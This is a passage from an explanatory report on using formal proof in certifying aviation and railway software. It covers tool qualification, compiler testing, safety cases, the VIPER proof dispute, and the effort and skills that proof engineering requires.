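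NASA commissioned a trial from Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa to investigate whether companies could qualify formal methods tools for aviation. Between 2014 and 2016 they prepared the evidence for a simulated qualification of Kind 2, an open-source model checker, and published it as an example for companies and authorities. In a parallel NASA study, Kestrel Technology and its partners did the same for another model checker, Java PathFinder, and for CodeHawk, which uses abstract interpretation. They also examined how to reduce the risks of using several tools in a chain. Neither team submitted its evidence to an authority for a real aircraft, so the studies show how to prepare an application but not whether it would succeed.

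In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated whether an applicant could avoid qualifying the model checker. The model checker would produce a proof certificate, which is a record of why its answer is right. A much simpler program would check the certificate, and only that program would need qualification.

The interlocking that defeated simple induction shows how this can work. To prove that the signals for its two conflicting routes are never green together, a certificate could consist of this statement:

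*the two routes are not both locked, and the two signals are not both green.*

The checker has to confirm three things:

- The statement is true at the start, when no route is locked and both signals are red.
- If it is true before a cycle, it is true afterwards. The interlocking locks at most one route, and at most one route was locked before, so at most one signal turns green.
- If it is true, the signals are not both green.

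The model checker may have to search for a long time to find a suitable statement, using complicated methods that its developers often revise. None of this affects the certificate checker. If a bug makes the model checker produce a wrong certificate, one of the three checks will fail. The applicant can also install a new version of the model checker without qualifying it. But the certificate checker cannot detect an error in the model, so engineers still have to verify the translation from the real design.

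### Compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the results. If one result differed from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several that companies routinely used for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of the widely used compiler GCC mistranslated a function that tested whether 1 was greater than 255, so that it returned true.

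Engineers often try to avoid such faults by switching off optimisation, the part of compilation that rewrites a program to make it faster. This helps, but Yang and colleagues found four bugs in GCC and 19 in another compiler, LLVM, that occurred even without it. Eleven of these 23 bugs made the compiler produce wrong code. The developers have fixed most of the bugs reported in these two compilers, and an aviation company would also analyse how its compiler had translated its program. The results are still a good reason not to treat a proof of source code as a proof of the executable.

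The verified compiler CompCert did much better. Csmith did find six faults that produced wrong code, all in the part that first reads the C program, which CompCert's developers had not proved. One concerned the expression

*−1 <= (1 && x).*

The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, so the comparison with −1 is always true. CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the comparison false. Partly in response to these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

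Two further bugs came from the formal description of the target processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the 16 bits available for it could hold nothing below −32,768. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into binary code, rejected the number, so the fault could not reach a running program unnoticed.

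Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors in its proved middle part, where other compilers had most of their serious bugs. This is some of the strongest evidence that proof removes faults from real software, because the researchers were independent of CompCert's developers and were trying hard to break it. But the result does not cover programs with floating-point numbers, which flight control software uses heavily, because the researchers' program generator, Csmith, did not then produce them.

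Proving a whole compiler correct can take several people many years. Scott and colleagues describe two alternatives. The compiler can add notes to its output that allow a separate tool to prove the result, or engineers can run the compiler and then prove that the particular output matches its source. They chose the second approach for Copilot and completed the verification tool in just under a year. For each monitor, the tool tries to prove that the generated C code always produces the same results as the original description.

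The tool soon found faults in Copilot. A function that gives the sign of a number should have returned 0 for zero, but the generated C code returned 1. Other faults produced incorrect C or unsafe memory use, and Copilot's developers have fixed them all. But engineers have to run the proof again for every monitor, and occasionally it never finishes. The proof also stops at an intermediate form of the C program, so a later stage of compilation could still introduce an error.

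### Hardware

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring several people on board. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airlines had to modify about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. Most returned to an earlier version of the software, while others needed different hardware.

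The explanation came from the manufacturer, and the software involved is not known to have been proved, since Airbus's published accounts of unit proof concern the A380, A400M and A350. The case still illustrates an assumption in almost every proof about a program, that a stored number will be the same when the program reads it back. In binary, 160 is 10100000. If radiation changes the first bit, the computer reads 00100000, which is 32. If the number is a speed, a function proved to calculate the correct braking distance for every speed will then give the distance for 32 instead of 160.

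An error-detecting code can reveal such a change. Suppose the computer stores every number multiplied by 7, so that 160 becomes 1,120. Changing one bit adds or subtracts a power of two, and no power of two is a multiple of 7. The corrupted number is therefore not a multiple of 7, and the computer can detect the error by dividing by 7. The check also works after addition, because the sum of two multiples of 7 is another multiple of 7. A larger multiplier makes it less likely that several changed bits will go unnoticed.

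Lecomte and colleagues stress that software cannot meet SIL 4 by itself, even if it was developed with B, because the safety demonstration must also consider how the hardware can fail. When Siemens's two translations of a B model disagreed, the system could stop the train. Because an aircraft cannot stop in flight, its designers must also provide another computer that can take over, and show that the same burst of radiation or software fault is unlikely to disable both.

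## What part do standards, assessors and expert judgement play?

No prover can establish that a braking formula is the right one, that a speed sensor reads within 5 per cent, or that two computers are unlikely to fail together. People have to judge these things, and others often accept the judgement because of who made it. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2019) summarises the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's three sources of knowledge about a system's dependability: observation, deduction from models, and authority. Tests are a form of observation, and proofs are a form of deduction. An authoritative argument supports a claim by the standing of its source, such as a standard, an expert or an approving body.

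### Where certification relies on authority

A railway supplier that chooses an approved combination of techniques from the standard's tables does not have to show that the techniques work, because the committee that wrote the standard has already vouched for them. When an assessor accepts proof in place of unit tests, the team on the next project can cite that decision as a precedent.

Aviation rules give precedent a formal role, for example in determining whether a company may keep the formal methods in an older DO-178B process. The FAA also lets applicants carry over approval data for some reusable software, such as an operating system, from one certification to another. But it never certifies software in isolation. Rushby explains that many hazards have come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems.

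Experts also review what no tool can check, such as whether a formal specification matches the written requirement. The FAA leaves much of its oversight to designated engineering representatives, whom it approves but who are employed by the companies they oversee. This looks like a conflict of interest. The argument for it is that these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would, and that the arrangement provides more reviewers. Rushby is less reassured when a company outsources software to a supplier whose representatives are external consultants, who may lack that knowledge.

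It is reasonable to defer to an authority who has reasons that others could examine and has had the chance to learn from mistakes in similar cases. Suppose a brake engineer confirms that a train's emergency brakes always deliver a certain minimum force. If she has trial results for this type of train on wet and icy rails, the safety case can rely on her statement, and an assessor with doubts can ask for the results. But if she copied the figure from the previous railway line, and the engineer there had copied it from an earlier line, then several experts have signed the figure without having a reason for it.

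Leaving out the reasons for objectives also causes trouble when an applicant wants to use a different method. DO-178B allowed an alternative if it served the intent of the objective it replaced, but did not make the intent of most objectives explicit. Modified condition/decision coverage, for example, can also expose vague requirements and unreachable code. An applicant who thought it served only to make testing thorough could have replaced it with a method that did not expose these problems. RTCA has since published a rationale for the objectives in a companion document, DO-248C. Rushby also wanted a full argument from the evidence the standard requires to the safety of the aircraft.

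### What supports the standards themselves

Rushby describes writing a standard as constructing a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. The committee presumably debates why each kind of evidence matters, but it generally does not record the argument, so outsiders must judge the standard mainly by its results.

DO-178B has 66 objectives. All of them apply at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. The tolerable rate for the failures associated with level A is 10⁻⁹ per hour, a hundred times lower than for level B, yet level A adds only one objective and more checking by independent people. The objectives all concern correctness, and nothing in them shows how one more could make failures a hundred times rarer. The probability that software is fault-free offers a way to connect correctness to failure rates, but nobody has measured how much each objective contributes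 to that probability.

The safety record is encouraging. When Rushby reviewed it in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, although software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents. The standard may deserve the credit, but Rushby lists other possible explanations:

- investigators study every accident and incident, and the industry learns from their reports;
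- passenger aircraft are much alike and change slowly, so one standard suits them all;
- few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture;
- aircraft manufacturers have worked closely with their suppliers.

These causes are hard to separate because no comparable fleet runs software developed without such a standard. If experience and culture account for much of the safety record, a new supplier that meets every objective may still produce less safe software than an established one.

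Rushby found that essentially all the failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. This suggests that the standard is effective at making code match its requirements but less effective at ensuring that the requirements are safe. The later 737 MAX accidents, which involved an unsafe requirement, fit this pattern.

Better incident data would help, but investigators rarely record what researchers need. Gleirscher and colleagues studied 377 reports from public databases covering aviation, rail, road vehicles, energy and other fields. The root-cause analyses were poor, and the reports seldom documented software faults or specification errors in enough detail to connect them to how engineers had developed the system. This lack of data also weakens the case for formal proof. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that strong evidence for the effectiveness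 of formal methods in practice is still scarce and much of what exists is anecdotal.

Wiels proposed the theorem that "if a software conforms to a standard, then it is correct". She did not think anyone could prove it, but hoped that stating it would clarify the problem. She compared certification to abstract interpretation, since both examine something simpler than the program, and asked whether certification is affordable, raises few false alarms and is sound.

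Wiels judged that certification does well on the first two, since it is feasible, though expensive at the top levels, and companies do not complain that it makes them correct harmless errors. One possible exception is the removal of dead code from software that engineers have already proved. Certification does less well on soundness, because certified software has had bugs. Proving the theorem would require a precise definition of "correct", and even a definition based on the system requirements would not allow for the possibility that those requirements are wrong. Wiels also set aside the assessors' work, so her theorem would not show whether a particular assessor had judged well.

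### Do people have to read a proof to believe it?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that even a proof depends on judgement, because people come to believe mathematical proofs through a social process. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. If the proof survives, others restate it, generalise it and use the result in their own work. Errors come to light along the way. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

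De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs of programs cannot go through this process because they are long, shallow and tedious. They imagined a programmer receiving a 20,000-line proof of a 300-line program. Nobody would read such a proof, and nobody would build on it either, because a small change to the program could require a new one. People would have to believe such proofs blindly or not at all. Worse, the word "verified" could persuade designers to remove other protections, so that any failure would be massive.

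They also made two logical objections. The first is that requirements begin as informal ideas, so the step from requirement to formal specification must be informal too. The second is that proving a program agrees with its specification is valuable only if people derived the two independently, but in real projects they change each in light of the other.

The article drew sharp replies. One critic, quoted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), denied that a "general election" could decide whether a theorem is correct. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra defended proofs of programs but wanted short, elegant ones that people could understand, and conceded that long formal proofs are unconvincing. Leslie Lamport, in a *Letter to the Editor*, thought the article made some excellent observations but presented a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a view of verification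 that only its most naive supporters held.

Long proofs are best checked by machine. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who proved the four-colour theorem with a computer in 1976, argued that when a proof is long and mostly calculation, a person checking it by hand is more likely to make a mistake than a machine. If a small, well-tested program checks every step, nobody has to read all of a 20,000-line proof. People can concentrate on the checker, which can be used for many proofs, and on the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

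Proved software has also attracted the kind of scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible. Outside researchers spent years of processor time trying to break the verified compiler CompCert, and others spent months looking for faults in three verified distributed systems. Both groups tested the programs, specifications and assumptions without having to read the proofs line by line, and the developers learned from what they found.

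Some of the article's predictions have failed, including the prediction that the message would never read "verified" for any real program. Airbus proved more than 3,200 functions in three products and can rerun the proofs when the code changes. The article's two logical objections have held up much better. Reviewers still have to compare each formal specification with its written requirement, and the Airbus developers who wrote code before its contract lost some of the independence that makes a proof convincing.

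MacKenzie's history also gives a reason not to credit proof with too much, because most software has become surprisingly reliable without it. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had raised this puzzle, and both he and MacKenzie suggested that better programming languages, defensive programming, inspection and testing had prevented many dangerous mistakes. MacKenzie wondered how long this would remain true as software became more complex.

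### The VIPER dispute

In 1991 a disagreement about the meaning of "proof" led to a lawsuit. During the 1980s, researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence had designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical systems. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, gives the designers credit for intending from the start that people should formally verify it. Their plan was to connect four descriptions of the chip, from a specification of what each instruction should do down to its individual logic gates. MacKenzie's account shows how far they had got when the dispute began:

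| Connection | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Specification to a more detailed description of each instruction | Machine-checked proof with over a million steps |
| Specification to a model of the chip's main components | Partial proof with over seven million steps |
| Main components to logic gates | Simulation and case-by-case checks |
| Logic gates to the physical chip | Two manufacturers using different processes, since no proof is possible |

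Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, produced both machine-checked proofs. She stopped work on the second in 1988 because finishing it would have taken much more effort and been of little research interest. By then companies were selling VIPER technology, and the technical press was reporting that the design had been mathematically proved free of faults. Cohn worried that such language would give people a false sense of security, since even a "correct" design might not do what its designers intended.

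NASA commissioned an assessment of VIPER from Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt at the American company Computational Logic. Brock and Hunt accepted only the first connection as a formal proof. For the gates, they found no proof that the designers had considered every case, or that they had correctly translated the specifications into the language used for simulation. John Cullyer, who had led the VIPER team, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of their draft.

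The customers were more concerned. In July 1990, Windley (1990) circulated a press report that VIPER's first commercial user, an Australian company developing a control system for railway signals and crossings, had threatened legal action. In January 1991, Charter Technologies, a small British company that had bought licences for VIPER technology, took the ministry to the High Court. One of its allegations was that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER as proved.

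The ministry contested the case. In May a defence minister told Parliament that theoreticians were debating how far VIPER was "proved" in a formal mathematical sense. According to Hansard (1991), the official record, he added that the ministry had used the best verification methods available and that nobody had found an error in the design. Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no judge ruled on what a proof is.

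Both sides of the VIPER dispute had a respectable definition of proof. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built a leading automatic prover, define a formal proof as a sequence of formulas in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed mechanical rule. By that definition, most of VIPER had no proof. Martyn Thomas, head of a British software company, objected that most of mathematics would then have no proof either. MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a proof, because mathematicians' standards have changed. Nineteenth-century mathematicians were not satisfied by arguments that their eighteenth-century predecessors had accepted.

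An assessor can avoid most of this trouble by refusing to accept the word "proved" on its own. The supplier should state which two descriptions the proof connects, what checked the proof, and what evidence covers the remaining steps. If the sales brochure had included a table like the one above, Charter would have known what the proof covered.

### A prescribed list or an explicit argument

Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, distinguish an argument about a product, such as "this system is free of this hazard", from an argument about a process, such as "the developers complied with this standard". A proof can directly support an argument about the product. Compliance supports an argument about the process, so someone must then explain why a compliant process should yield a safe product. A safety case is meant to include that explanation.

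Rushby sees advantages in both standards and explicit safety cases. A standard contains the experience of many people and sets a minimum that most systems can safely rely on. However, it changes slowly, and it may require too much work on one part of an unusual system and too little on another. An explicit safety case can fit the system closely and leave out unnecessary work, but a single project's argument may receive less scrutiny than a standard used by a whole industry. Railway suppliers combine the two by developing software under EN 50716 and then using their compliance as evidence in the safety case.

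A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review condemned its safety case, which had failed to identify the danger. Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that the safety case format invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, whereas hazard analysis starts from the ways it could cause harm. This objection is serious when engineers write the safety case at the end of a project, but weaker if they start from the hazards and someone outside the team is responsible for attacking the argument. Compliance has a similar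 problem, because a team that wants approval can look for the easiest way to satisfy each objective.

### Overarching Properties and Assurance 2.0

Two proposals try to make the reasoning more explicit. The FAA worked with NASA and industry on the Overarching Properties, which could give applicants an alternative to a long list of objectives. An applicant would have to show three properties:

- intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want;
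- correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions;
- innocuity: any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The autopilot's speed limiter shows why all three are necessary. The version that always returned zero met its only requirement but failed on intent. The version that also overwrote a stored altitude would fail on innocuity. Proof is most useful for correctness and can help with innocuity, but people have to judge intent. The approach also makes the authority's job harder, because the authority must decide whether an argument is convincing rather than just check that each item on a list is complete.

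Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way to write safety cases. At each step of the argument, the lower claims must be enough to establish the claim above them, with no unexplained gap. Engineers also record "defeaters", which are reasons that a claim or argument might be wrong, and show how they have dealt with each one. This is meant to counter confirmation bias by making the search for objections part of the work.

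Evidence also has to distinguish true claims from false ones. Suppose a set of tests would pass 99 per cent of the time if the software were safe, and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. A pass is then very weak evidence of safety, because it is only 1.1 times as likely with safe software as with unsafe software. If unsafe software would pass only 1 per cent of the time, a pass is 99 times as likely with safe software and is strong evidence. In practice somebody has to estimate these percentages, so the method still depends on expert judgement, but it opens that judgement to criticism.

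### One proof in a safety case

Suppose the top claim of a small safety case is that a train always stops before the end of its permitted track. The argument is that this follows from five narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Judgement still needed |
|---|---|---|
| If the software orders braking whenever the distance left is no longer than the braking distance, the train stops in time | Hazard analysis, brake trials | Did the trials include the worst conditions? |
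| The source code gives this order for every speed and distance in the stated range | Formal proof | Does the formal specification match the requirement, and is the prover reliable enough? |
| The compiled program behaves like the source code | Analysis of the translation, tests on the target | Do they cover the compiler options in use? |
| The speed and distance that reach the program are accurate enough | Sensor tests | Are the assumed limits on wheel slip right for this line? |
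| The computer gives the order on time and the brakes obey it | Timing analysis, hardware tests | Have engineers considered every way the equipment can fail? |

In the table, the proof is evidence for only the second claim. Someone also has to judge whether the five claims together are enough. If the author had forgotten the fifth claim, the brakes could fail to respond to the order even though the table would still look complete and the proof would still be valid.

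The top claim in a real safety case would include a failure rate, whereas the proof shows that something never happens as long as its assumptions hold. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) connect the two by giving each assumption a rate at which it may fail. Suppose the railway allows one overrun in 10⁸ hours, or 10 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers could allow 4 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for brakes weaker than assumed, the same for sensor errors, and 10⁻⁹ for the computer. The total is 9 × 10⁻⁹, which is within the limit. Adding the rates does not underestimate the risk from these failures, even if they are not independent. The sum excludes the possibility that the specification or the proof is wrong, so the assessor must consider that separately.

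Krook and colleagues apply the idea to automated cars. They allow a collision with a pedestrian at under 10 km/h no more than once in 100,000 hours. If a car on a road where it drives at 30 km/h has a potentially dangerous encounter with a pedestrian every 100 hours, the chance of such a collision must be no more than one in a thousand per encounter. Engineers can divide this figure among the assumptions of the proof, though it depends on estimates of how often pedestrians appear.

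### Making proof evidence readable

An assessor who wants to examine the proof behind the second claim may find thousands of formulas written for a machine. Scott and colleagues address this problem in their verifier for Copilot, the NASA tool that generates monitoring programs. For each statement it has proved, the verifier can display a description of the statement's purpose, the formula and the query sent to the solver, so an auditor can trace a claim to the individual piece of evidence.

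Their example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18 °C and turns it off above 21 °C. The verifier first proves that the five starting values in the C program match those in the original description. It then proves 44 statements about what happens when a new reading arrives:

- ten concern whether the stored temperatures still match;
- thirty concern whether the program stays within the memory set aside for them;
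- four concern whether both versions switch the heating at the same moments and report the same temperature.

Scott and colleagues arrange some of these in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram that links each claim to the narrower claims and evidence supporting it. The diagram can also record assumptions, such as that the heating control code does not overwrite the monitor's memory and that the tools accurately represent the meaning of both programs. For the original description, the developers have no robust test of the second assumption beyond careful engineering and comparison by hand with another Copilot tool.

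The team has used the verifier for monitors on NASA drones, which warn of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying them, the engineers combined the proof with randomised tests for crashes, and tests and measurements of running time and memory use. The proof showed that the C code matched the monitor's description, but people who understood the drone still had to judge whether the description covered every dangerous change.

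It is still unknown whether auditors will find this evidence convincing. Scott and colleagues say this work is ongoing and plan to revise the formats and explanations with auditors' help. A clear diagram could also make a bad argument more persuasive, so a useful trial would give auditors some proofs with a missing assumption or a wrong specification and count how many of these flaws they notice.

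## What must formal methods experts and proof engineers be able to do?

The formal methods expert decides what to prove, how to model it and how to justify the result to an assessor. The expert is also mainly responsible for finding missing assumptions and wrong specifications, ideally long before an auditor sees the proof. This requires knowing what could make a train overrun, for example. The proof engineer writes, completes and maintains the proofs, and needs to know why a prover has stopped. One person may do both jobs on a small project, but the skills differ.

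### Choosing what to prove

Few projects can prove everything, so the expert must choose what to prove. In EN 50716, CENELEC suggests several ways to keep the work manageable. Engineers can limit formal methods to the most critical components, or to requirements and high-level designs that leave out most of the detail. They can also reduce the range of each variable in a model, or divide the model into layers. The expert must know how each shortcut limits what the proof establishes. For example, a proof about a model in which speed ranges only from 0 to 10 does not apply to a train at 160 km/h unless the expert also shows that the small range represents the large one.

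The expert then turns the written requirement into a formal one. Suppose a train protection program calculates braking distance in whole metres. A train travelling at speed *v*, in metres per second, with a deceleration of *a* needs *v*² ÷ 2*a* metres to stop. The written requirement may not mention rounding, but rounding down would make the train brake too late. The expert therefore requires the calculated distance, *b*, never to be too short:

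*for every speed v and deceleration a, 2 × a × b ≥ v × v.*

The algebra is easy, but choosing the direction of the inequality takes knowledge of trains. The software must round up the braking distance and round down the distance left to the end of the permitted track. A proof would succeed with either direction, as long as the code matched it.

The expert also has to know what EN 50716 allows. For components at SIL 3 and SIL 4, CENELEC highly recommends formal proof but makes dynamic analysis and testing mandatory. (Verifysoft's summary of the standard understates this by describing dynamic tests as highly recommended at every SIL.) The expert therefore can't promise that proof will eliminate component tests. But CENELEC lets engineers measure the coverage of components while they test the integrated software, so the expert can propose proving each component and postponing its tests until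 integration.

### Diagnosing an unproved obligation

Suppose the programmer implements the braking calculation as

*b = (v × v + 2 × a − 1) ÷ (2 × a),*

where the division discards any remainder. At 5 metres per second and a deceleration of 1, the true distance is 12.5 metres and the program gives 26 ÷ 2 = 13. The program obtains *a* by calling another function, which looks up the deceleration that the brakes guarantee. The tool generates the proof obligation for the expert's inequality and reports that it is unproved, often without a useful reason. The proof engineer has to find out why.

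It makes sense to look for a mistake first, because a false statement cannot be proved. If the programmer had forgotten to add 2 × *a* − 1, the program would give 25 ÷ 2, rounded down to 12 metres. The obligation would then be false, because 2 × 1 × 12 = 24 is less than 25. The train would start to brake with 12 metres left and overrun by half a metre. Finding this mistake takes the skills of a good tester, who tries small numbers and awkward cases. The mistake may also be in the model. According to *Proof Hints for Event-B* (2012), failed proofs usually point to a problem there and a way to fix it, such as making an event's condition stricter or adding an invariant.

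If the code is right, a hypothesis may be missing. The lookup function may always return at least 1, while its contract specifies only a whole number. The prover relies on the contract, which allows *a* to be 0, so it cannot rule out a division by zero. Running the program would not reveal that the contract is too weak, because the function never returns 0. The engineer must trace where *a* comes from, strengthen the contract to "at least 1" and prove that the lookup function fulfils it. If the values come from a data file for each type of train, the bound becomes an assumption about the data, and the expert must arrange for someone to check it.

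*Your Proof Fails?* (2015) describes STADY, a tool that automates much of this diagnosis by testing. It looks for an input that makes the code violate its specification, and for a case in which a called function's contract is too weak. If it explores every path through the program and finds neither, it attributes the failure to the prover. The engineer can then work on the proof instead of looking for a bug. But exploring every path may be practical only for a reduced range of inputs, and the result then covers only that range.

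The remaining possibility is that the obligation is true but the prover cannot prove it. Automatic provers often struggle when a formula multiplies and divides unknown numbers, as this one does. A person can supply the missing step. The division leaves a remainder, *r*, between 0 and 2*a* − 1, so

*v × v + 2a − 1 = 2a × b + r.*

Rearranging gives

*2a × b = v × v + (2a − 1 − r).*

The part in brackets cannot be negative, so 2*a* × *b* is at least *v* × *v*. The engineer adds the limits on *r* as a new hypothesis, proves it, and lets the prover complete the rest of the proof. *Proof Hints for Event-B* lists adding a hypothesis among the common steps in interactive proof, along with selecting hypotheses and splitting a proof into cases.

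Selecting hypotheses matters because large B models produce very large proof obligations. An obligation includes the properties of every constant in the components it refers to, even if only a few are relevant, and each refinement adds the context of all the earlier ones. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) reports that some obligations contain more than 4,000 hypotheses. A prover can run out of time before it uses a simple one, such as the fact that *a* is at least 1. The interface described in the paper lets engineers write a script that extracts the relevant hypotheses into a "mini-lemma" and submits it to the provers. This is safe because anything that follows from some of the hypotheses also follows from all of them, so leaving out a necessary one can only make the proof fail.

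Adding a rule is riskier. An engineer in a hurry might add this one:

*for every n and every m above 0, m × (n ÷ m) = n.*

The rule is true in ordinary arithmetic but false when division discards the remainder, since 2 × (25 ÷ 2) is then 24 instead of 25. With this rule, the prover would accept the faulty program that makes the train overrun. A proof engineer must therefore be able to prove new rules and to doubt any that suddenly make a difficult proof obligation easy.

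Interactive work takes most of the time spent on proof because a person must work on each difficult obligation. The typical train protection model that Lecomte and colleagues describe has about 3,900 obligations that need interactive proof. If each took half an hour, they would take 1,950 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The schedule is also hard to predict. Donaldson writes that people using a proof assistant never know how close they are to the end. A minor lemma may turn out to need an extra condition, which the engineer must then carry through every theorem that depends on the lemma.

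### Writing proofs that survive changes

Interactive proofs are also the ones most likely to break when the model changes. A proof engineer can reduce the damage by separating the general mathematics from the details of the program. The braking proof depends on a fact that has nothing to do with trains:

*for every n from 0 upward and every m above 0, m × ((n + m − 1) ÷ m) ≥ n.*

If the engineer proves this once as a separate lemma, the proof will still work after a change of units, a new brake model or a renamed variable. A script that instead refers to "the twelfth hypothesis" may fail as soon as a designer adds another hypothesis above it.

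Automatic proofs can break as well. Donaldson explains that tools based on SMT solvers may fail to prove an obligation after an engineer renames a variable or reorders assertions. Amazon Web Services, which has used the verification language Dafny heavily, reported that small, seemingly unrelated edits caused previously verified production code to fail verification, and it published advice on structuring programs to reduce the risk. Engineers on its formally verified authorisation system said the problem grew with the code until it delayed deployments. A proof engineer should therefore treat a proof that only just finishes within the time limit as one that still needs work.

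Large proofs also have to be divided among several people. Ideally, each person would prove one part against a small, stable interface, but the seL4 project found that interfaces were rarely small or stable. Its engineers could still share the work because they had designed a suitable set of proof rules for each major step. Designing such rules is closer to software architecture than to solving individual mathematical problems.

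### How much effort seL4 and CompCert took

The operating system kernel seL4 is often cited to show how much effort proof takes, but published figures for it range from 12 to 25 person-years because they include different work. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, gives the figure of 25. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025), which describes a newer operating system built on seL4, gives the figure of 12.

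| Person-years | What the figure includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 25 | Design, documentation, implementation and verification, including new research and tools | Trustworthy Systems |
| about 20 | The initial correctness proofs | Ringer and colleagues |
| about 12 | One-off engineering cost of the verification | Heiser and colleagues |
| about 1 | Re-verification after the team added one feature | Donaldson |

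The 12 person-years probably leave out research and general tools that a later project could reuse. Heiser and colleagues also estimate the cost at $350 a line, which comes to about $3 million for the 8,500 lines they count.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. According to Trustworthy Systems, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, but not the assembly language or the code that starts the kernel. The whole proof development ran to about 200,000 lines, or 3,500 printed pages. Donaldson reports that about 165,000 of these lines were refinement proofs, or 22 for every verified line of C.

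The ratio was much lower for the compiler CompCert, at just over five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Donaldson divides CompCert's 42,000 lines into about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for the meaning of the languages it handles and 32,000 for the correctness proof. One likely reason for the lower ratio is that CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, whereas the seL4 team had to reason about C. A ratio from one project is therefore a poor basis for estimating another project's.

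Researchers who studied the seL4 proofs and other large software proofs found that the size of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves. Splitting a system into ten separate components, each with a specification one tenth as long, should therefore reduce the total proof to about a tenth of its size. Heiser and colleagues apply the same rule to effort and conclude that designers should keep components small and their interfaces narrow. Their own operating system follows this advice, but they have left its verification for later, so it does not yet provide evidence of the saving. Engineers would also have to prove that the components work together, which would reduce the saving.

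The effort of re-verifying changes matters more to a railway or aircraft supplier, whose software may stay in use for decades. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 took about a person-year of re-verification, or 5 to 8 per cent of the effort for the original proofs, depending on the figure used. A few features of that size each year would occupy a small team full time.

These figures are a poor guide to the cost of unit proof at Airbus, where an automatic prover checks one function at a time and seldom needs a person's help. The seL4 team proved far more about how the parts of its program work together, and did most of the proof by hand.

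### Competence and independence on railway projects

Railway standards regulate the people as well as the software. The edition of EN 50128 that SIST (2011) published in Slovenia added definitions of roles and competencies, and named ten roles. EN 50716 has nine, because it gives the integrator's work to the implementer. The other eight are the requirements manager, designer, tester, verifier, validator, assessor, project manager and configuration manager. Neither list includes a formal methods expert or a proof engineer.

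The supplier therefore has to fit formal methods experts and proof engineers into the named roles. An engineer who writes a B model and refines it into code is a designer or implementer. One who proves properties of code that another company wrote, as RATP's engineers have done, has a verification role. Because verifiers may not write the requirements, design or code, a supplier with only one formal methods expert cannot have that person both write the formal specification and act as its verifier.

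From SIL 1 upward, verifiers may also carry out tests if another verifier or a validator reviews the work. A stricter set of rules in EN 50128, quoted in the Chinese e-book chapter *软件管理与组织* ("Software management and organisation"), bars a verifier from also being a tester, an integrator or a validator.

CENELEC also lets a verifier accept tests a designer or implementer has run, if the documentation is complete and the verifier records why the evidence is acceptable. It seems reasonable to treat proofs the same way, since it matters little who found a proof if a trustworthy program has checked it. It matters much more that someone independent reviews the specification, the assumptions and any rules the proof engineer added.

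The supplier must keep evidence of each person's knowledge, qualifications, experience and training, and the assessor must judge whether that person is competent. People must then maintain their competence, which they can demonstrate with a logbook of their work. If a project needs skills that the standard does not list for a role, the supplier must define them in its software quality assurance plan. Formal proof skills clearly belong in that plan, and a useful entry would be more specific than "trained in B". For example, it might require a proof engineer to have diagnosed a set of failed proof obligations, some of them false, without adding an invalid proof rule.

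Assessors also need the relevant knowledge, since CENELEC requires them to be competent in the technologies they assess. A supplier that adopts an unusual proof method may train its own staff easily but struggle to find an assessor who can question the result.

### How hard are these skills to learn?

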